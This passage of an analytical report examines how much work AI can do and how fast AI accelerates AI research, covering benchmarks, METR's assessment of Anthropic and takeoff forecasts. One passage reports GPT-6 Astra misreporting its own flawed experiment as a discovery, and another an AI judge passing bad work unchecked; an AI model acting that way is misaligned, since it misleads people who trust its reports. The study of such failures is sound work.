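The last row can't describe all of AI's revenue, because AI would then be doing nearly a quarter of the world's paid work. Much of the spending replaces no human work, because it pays for failed attempts, hobbies, and work that nobody would have bought at human prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Adding that to the two companies' revenue raises the share to about 0.6%, although some of the value comes from leisure and the estimate covers only the United States. A ratio between $1 and $10 therefore seems more plausible than $100.

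Double counting, by contrast, makes the total too high. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, and the cloud company keeps $25. If Anthropic reports the full $100 and a forecaster adds the cloud company's AI sales, the forecaster counts the same purchase twice. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was $20 billion too high because it included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do. Using $70 billion would raise the share only from 0.24% to 0.28%, so this error matters much less than the choice of ratio.

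Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to manipulate. By his figures, the combined revenue of leading developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue depends on how much people use AI, so low revenue is weak evidence that AI's abilities are low.

### Tests on samples of real work

Researchers can also give AI work that professionals do and ask experts to judge the result. OpenAI's GDPval does this for the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. According to Epoch AI, it covers the five highest-earning occupations in each sector that are mainly digital, with tasks such as preparing a price quote or reporting on an insurance claim. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. An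 expert in the field compares the AI's version with a person's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients bought on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them, including animated advertisements, floor plans and music arrangements. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the test leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients and anything whose success takes a long time to judge.

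*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with APEX-Agents, in which AI does banking, consulting and legal tasks with many irrelevant files present. The table adds two other tests with results from autumn 2026.

| Test | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, taking people 7 hours on average | 74% as good as or better than the expert's (February 2026) |
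| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks, taking about 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, taking 29 hours on average | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research | 65% of the criteria for human employees, with no task fully passed (October 2026) |

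Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* attributes the AutomationBench score to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than the model it replaced, but a forecaster cannot tell from the gain alone what share of the work AI can do.

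These scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest setting, but completed 2.5% of the freelance projects at a lower setting. Neither result is an estimate for the whole economy. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while most of the freelance projects involve images, sound or 3D models, which AI handled much worse.

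The best model's score on freelance projects rose from 2.5% completed in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports. The next best model scored 21.3%, so most of the rise since July comes from a single system.

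A score like this can jump even when AI improves gradually, because a project counts only once the whole result is good enough. For example, none of a model's logos count while they improve steadily from poor to nearly professional, and then many count at once after a little more improvement. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found mostly gradual improvement, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

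AI models can score well on a task without producing work that is usable as it stands, as Epoch AI found when it tested them on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, then presented the resulting failures as a discovery about the models. In November, Hong tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

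This test is also biased against AI in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, automation will always look far away.

### From a finished task to a finished job

All three tests that Brand and Burnham examined give the AI one set of instructions and grade one set of results. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, follow company policy and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores well on these tests to change how people work more than it eliminates jobs, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

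Suppose an analyst writes reports that take seven hours each. AI drafts them, the analyst spends an hour checking each draft, and 26% of the drafts are so poor that the analyst starts again:

1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours per report

AI's drafting saves the analyst 60% of the time and could count towards the 20% milestone, but the firm still needs an analyst to check the work and talk to clients. The tests leave out those tasks, so a forecaster who treats a score of 74% on GDPval as 74% of an occupation's work overestimates AI's share.

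Checking work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and calibrated it using earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It often failed to properly open and inspect the files. A company that relied on such a judge would send its clients a lot of bad work.

Cost also matters, because a task counts towards the milestone only if replacing people is profitable. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every Fable 5.2 attempt cost that much, its 41.3% success rate would bring the cost of each success to $363 ($150 ÷ 0.413), excluding the cost of finding the failures. Clients had paid a median of $200 and an average of $633 per project. Actual AI spending is probably lower, since most attempts stay under the limit, but AI may still be unprofitable for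 many of the cheaper projects it can do. Prices may fall fast, though. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task.

The headline score also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 architectural model, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay. Scale Labs' measure of dollars earned, which adds up the prices of the projects AI completes, is closer to his approach. GDPx, a test of 206 tasks, is further from it by design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most, and left out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their choice of fields makes GDPx useful for comparing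 expensive models but unsuitable for estimating a share of the whole economy.

### Use, productivity and employment

Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI. This measures how many people use AI, not how much work it does for them:

share of tasks automated = share of workers who use AI × share of their work that they hand over

If 53% of workers handed over 2% of their work, AI would have automated about 1% of tasks.

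The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of studies of the tasks people use Claude for. In the first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues matched about four million conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. They found that in about 36% of occupations, at least some people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. People handed the task over in 43% of conversations and worked on it with Claude in the rest. But the index doesn't measure how much of the work Claude does. If 500 accountants out of a million ask it about a tax rule, the task appears in the data even though AI does almost none of that work. The index also leaves out use of other companies' models, and the conversations don't show whether anyone used the answers.

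Official surveys count the firms that use AI, and the share of firms using AI can be far above or below the share of work that AI does. The US Census Bureau found that about 9% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from under 4% in late 2023. In that figure, a bakery that writes one advertisement with AI counts the same as a bank that processes most of its loans with it. The Census Bureau's question also left out AI used elsewhere in a business, such as in accounting.

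Productivity statistics avoid this problem because they measure output, not users, but AI's effect is still too small to stand out. By Davidson's figures, automating another 1% of tasks in a year would raise output by about 0.5%. That would lift American productivity growth from its long-run rate of 1.9% to about 2.4%, a change well within its ordinary year-to-year variation. The statistics also leave out most of the value of free services. They can rule out AI having taken over a large share of work, but not a share of 1% or 2%.

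Employment has changed more clearly in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, after late 2022. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 2.3 million contracts, described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), found that demand on Upwork fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories after ChatGPT's release. The posted hourly rate also became a better predictor of who got hired, while qualifications and client ratings became worse predictors.

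These figures don't convert easily into a share of tasks. AI can automate work without reducing employment if lower prices lead customers to buy more of it, and employment can fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI and Upwork found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, so one category of work can shrink while another grows.

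Announced job cuts are an even worse guide. American companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about 0.06% of American jobs. The count leaves out cuts that companies made without mentioning AI, and jobs they stopped hiring for. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

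### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known case for a small effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would raise American total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and equipment, over ten years:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 19.9% |
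| Part of it that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on that work | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | **0.66%** |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 4.6%, his estimate of the share of tasks AI would affect over the decade. He lowered the final result to 0.53% because early studies of AI had tested relatively easy tasks.

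The most direct reply is that these inputs describe early systems. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to build a separate system for each use, whereas one language model can do many kinds of work. The 27% comes from experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier. If firms could profitably hand half of the exposed work to AI and save half of its labour cost, the gain would be 2.7%, four times Acemoglu's estimate. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different readings of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade.

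Acemoglu also left out research done by AI. This omission matters most if AI improves itself, because the list of exposed tasks would then grow during the ten years. His method is still useful for checking claims about the present. It shows why AI that can help with a fifth of all work may add less than 1% to productivity, and why a large exposure figure does not mean the economy has reached the 20% milestone.

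### A rough estimate for late 2026

No single source gives the share of tasks that one copy of an AI system can readily perform, but a forecaster can estimate it by multiplying two guesses. Perhaps 20–40% of pay for cognitive work goes to self-contained computer tasks, and AI can do perhaps 25–60% of those tasks profitably after the cost of checking. Together these give a range of 5% to 24%. The second guess draws on the test scores, but nobody has measured the first.

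A higher estimate is defensible. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the model as almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But it adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs, which is why the first guess is no higher than 40%.

Replacing everyone who does those tasks also requires enough chips to run the AI. Todd estimates that the world's chips could do the work of about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. At $50 an hour, a typical US white-collar wage, and 2,000 hours a year, that work would be worth $10 trillion, or 20% of the world's pay. At the world's average pay of about $14,000 a year, it would be worth only $1.4 trillion, or 3%. Chip supply has grown since that estimate, but better models may need more computation per worker, and companies already use many of the chips for other things. Chips may therefore limit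 automation more now than in most runs of Davidson's simulation.

AI revenue is the best starting point for estimating what share of work people have actually handed over to AI. If each dollar of revenue replaces $1 to $10 of human work, that share is 0.2–2.4%, which is consistent with productivity statistics that show no large change.

The ranges below are judgements, each with roughly an 80% chance of containing the true value. They imply about a 10% chance that AI could already automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

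| | Can perform | Could automate | Has automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | GDPval, Remote Labor Index, Epoch Automation Reports | The same tests, with the cost of AI and the supply of chips | Revenue, use of AI, productivity, employment |
| Likely to make the share look too high | Clear instructions and no contact with clients | Ignoring the cost of checking | Counting users instead of work, and counting sales twice |
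| Likely to make the share look too low | Dropping tasks once AI can do them | Using today's prices when they are falling fast | Low prices and free use |
| Range for late 2026 | 5–25% | 3–20% | 0.2–2.5% |
| Largest uncertainty | How much paid work resembles the test tasks | How many people the world's chips could replace | How much human work each dollar of revenue replaces |

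## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters can now use data from inside AI companies to check whether AI progress speeds up when AI does research. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, because no leading developer keeps a comparison team that works without AI, so forecasters use indirect measures. These are, from weakest to strongest evidence, the share of code that AI writes, researchers' own estimates, controlled trials, the share of research that AI leads, and the pace at which new models improve.

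Estimates of the speedup vary widely. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimates differ partly because of exaggeration and partly because a large gain in one kind of work produces a smaller gain in the final result.

### The share of code that AI writes

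Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. We can infer little about speed from that figure alone, because a team could have AI write 90% of a program and still take as long as it would have without AI.

The amount of code is somewhat more informative. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI then makes coding eight times as fast:

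gain = 10 ÷ (5/8 + 5) = 1.78 times

Even instant coding would leave five days of other work, so the gain could never reach more than two.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined a related figure, which is that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. An eightfold increase in code output is a bigger change than an eightfold increase in coding speed. In the example, the researcher who codes eight times as fast finishes only 1.78 times as many projects, and so writes only 1.78 times as much code. To write eight times as much, researchers must be using extra code in place of some of their other work, for instance by running ten versions of an experiment instead of working out which one is best.

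How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the elasticity is 1 and coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, then

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83 times

The result barely changes at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Increase in coding speed needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
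| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speedup is enough, because people spend most of their day coding.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but Kwa considers several reasons why it may not be. AI may speed up simple code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to 2.3–2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, the uplift falls to 1.8–2.1. People also use AI to write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching AI agents work. On the other hand,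 AI probably helps with more than coding. If it makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Faster researchers also have to share the company's experiment compute. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

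research speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55

if the amount of computation stays the same. The eightfold increase in code then shrinks in two steps.

| What increases | With equally valuable code | With Kwa's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 times | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.83 times | 2.5 times |
| Pace of research | 1.77 times | 1.66 times |

Doubling the pace of research would require each researcher to get about 3.5 times as much done. The 1.77 is close to the 1.78 in the ten-day example only by coincidence, since the first comes from limited computation and the second from work that code cannot replace.

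Putting the filing's 45-fold increase into the same formulas gives a speed-up of 2.8, which is probably too high. Kwa expects the waste from badly allocated time to grow as AI makes coding faster. The filing also counts engineers and uses a different starting period, so its figure is not directly comparable with those in his series.

### What researchers report

Surveys can cover all of researchers' work, but researchers may not know how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold at the median, depending on the question, and their speed 3-fold. Asked the same question about different years, the workers put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027.

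AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work, because they use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart is worth only two hours of their time. The researcher made the chart ten times as fast but gained only one hour's worth of value.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In March 2026, they reported a median fourfold increase in output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR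 treated them as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate, Greenblatt's formula would convert it to a research speed-up of 3.9.

More careful surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

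OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 30% of their team's computation or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026. If research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computation to the power 0.45, as Greenblatt suggests, these answers imply the following speed-ups:

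from computation: 1 ÷ 0.7^0.45 = 1.17 times

from headcount: 1 ÷ 0.6^0.55 = 1.32 times

The headcount figure is probably a little high, because Greenblatt's exponent applies to faster researchers, and losing part of a team usually does less damage than slowing everyone down. Both figures are rough and rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade. But they suggest that people value AI's help less when they have to say what they would trade for it than when they estimate their own productivity.

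### Controlled trials

Researchers can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions by randomizing when people may use it. In 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks from their own projects and allowed AI on a random selection of them. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

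The slowdown is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. Their misjudgement still matters because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI, a cause that would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the following February that the results suggested a speed-up, but that the method was no longer reliable. Many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined, and it could not reliably record how long some developers spent on each task.

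The refusals probably made the measured speed-up too small. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and refuse to give it up, while the others work 10% faster and agree to take part. The trial would measure a gain of only 10%. By July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had ruled out such a trial.

Randomized trials give the clearest evidence that AI changes how fast developers work, but these trials covered separate programming tasks outside AI companies. Finishing such tasks faster doesn't necessarily help train better models, so data from the companies' own research is more relevant to how much AI speeds up AI research.

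### The share of research that AI leads

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

By the earlier formula for the minimum increase in output, an AI share of 26% gives a speed-up of at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if supervising AI takes up much of the time saved or if AI leads mostly the less important work. The 26% share is far above the share of cognitive work handed to AI across the economy, which is probably 2.5% or less. This fits the expectation that AI research will be automated early.

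Anthropic's August risk report included a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, and progress on it has been uneven. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system codenamed Model 2 scored 62.8%.

OpenAI reported that from March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate when working without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with the categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

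| Kind of research work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

The weaker categories limit how much AI can do unattended. If a project needed AI to write code for running a model, launch a training run and monitor it, and success at each task was independent, AI would finish all three only 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79). OpenAI's researchers also report that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a long time to correct.

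Even so, the researchers use the agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users would each have cost at least $23,000 a day. Use on this scale suggests that the agents are valuable, but it is an input to research and could grow tenfold without speeding up progress at all.

### Time horizons

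The remaining approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and times people doing them.
2. It has a model attempt each task and records how often the model succeeds.
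3. It fits a curve to the results, which normally falls from near-certain success on short tasks to frequent failure on long ones.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work for 12 hours or that it succeeds reliably. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and half its attempts fail.

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 had one of 4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 3 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR had earlier found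 a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, so the new pace is about a fifth faster, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it wouldn't change how fast the horizons double. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

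METR's tasks may not resemble research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require care with a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, mostly from its own network.

METR has since added tasks that require more judgement, and models do worse on them. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so the models' failure to do it is direct evidence that time horizons on checkable tasks overstate how much of research AI can do.

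### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the most direct evidence so far about the pace of progress inside a leading developer. METR examined the company from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

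In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic calculates AECI scores from both internal and public benchmarks. METR compared how many AECI points Anthropic's models gained per year before and after October 2025. The table also includes the checks that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes.

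| Comparison with the earlier pace | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| Growth of the index under other choices of analysis | | 1.1–2.9 |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3–3 |

With the index growing 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. This estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. In September, before METR included the newest of them, Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7.

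METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then

speed-up from AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

Applying the same share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6. These figures slightly understate the full research speed-up, because they compare the present with a period when researchers already had some help from AI. An estimate of 1.8 is close to the 1.66 to 1.77 that follows from Kwa's analysis and far below the staff's 12. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

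METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. This counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of experiment compute would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour. However, METR had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

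### Objections to the estimate

**The evidence is mostly secret.** Outsiders cannot check how METR weighed the redacted data, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the 80% figure in particular without public support. METR's independence offers some reassurance, and the published index alone gives nearly the same answer as METR's overall judgement, which is also reassuring.

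**The earlier pace may have been unusually slow.** METR lists this among its reasons for caution. Suppose Anthropic would normally have gained 10 points a year but gained only 7.4 because of temporary problems. A current pace of 14 points would be 1.9 times the earlier pace but only 1.4 times the normal one. The choice of models can also distort the comparison. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. In its analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated, it arranges the data in four ways and fits eight growth curves to each.

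**Anthropic is only one company.** Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up. A forecast for the whole frontier should therefore give the 1.4 considerable weight.

**Other inputs also grew.** In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out only training compute as an explanation. More staff or experiment compute could explain some of the rest. METR saw data on both, but its 80% figure is still a guess.

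**The index covers tasks that are easy to check.** Naam makes the strongest case that this matters, using the success rates Google and OpenAI have published for AI on real tasks inside their companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

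Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain nearly all of the difference at a 50% success rate, because OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which are about a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. But it cannot explain the 33-fold difference at an 80% success rate. AI is evidently much less reliable on real work than on benchmarks, even for short tasks.

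Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Progress was faster on longer tasks. In October the agents succeeded on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March. At a success rate of about a quarter, the length of task they could do more than doubled in seven months. AI's ability to do longer tasks seems to be improving faster than its reliability, so researchers can hand over bigger tasks but still have to check the results.

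METR thinks it may also have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, if AI takes over more research tasks, or if the index understates real effects, as it sometimes has.

Taken at face value, METR's estimate would considerably shorten the time between economic milestones. At the growth rates used earlier, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 3.4 years. If all leading developers sustained twice that pace, it would take 1.7 years, or between 1.1 and 2.6 years across METR's range. At 1.4 times the pace, it would take 2.4 years. These figures assume that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other cognitive work, and Naam's evidence weakens this assumption most. A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which requires returns to research above one.

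### Anthropic's threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is compressing two years of AI progress into one. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the acceleration in progress was well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that the gains were concentrated in engineering and smaller in research judgement.

By August, Anthropic was much less certain about the speed-up than its public statements suggested. Its public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed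 that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is compatible with METR's estimates. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by slightly less than a factor of two.

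## Comparing published forecasts and checking them against events

Most published forecasts of takeoff speed predate the measurements from inside AI companies, so those measurements can partly test them. Testing them requires first recording, in comparable terms, each forecast's start and end milestones, the predicted time between them, how much AI speeds up research at each stage, and whether training compute keeps growing.

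### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland warned in the scenario that much of it was guesswork. A separate document, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives the calculation behind the last part of the story. It assumes that AI automates coding in March 2027 and estimates what would follow.

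| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 times | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250 times | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
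| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any person | 2,000 times | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The first three milestones also require that a company be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

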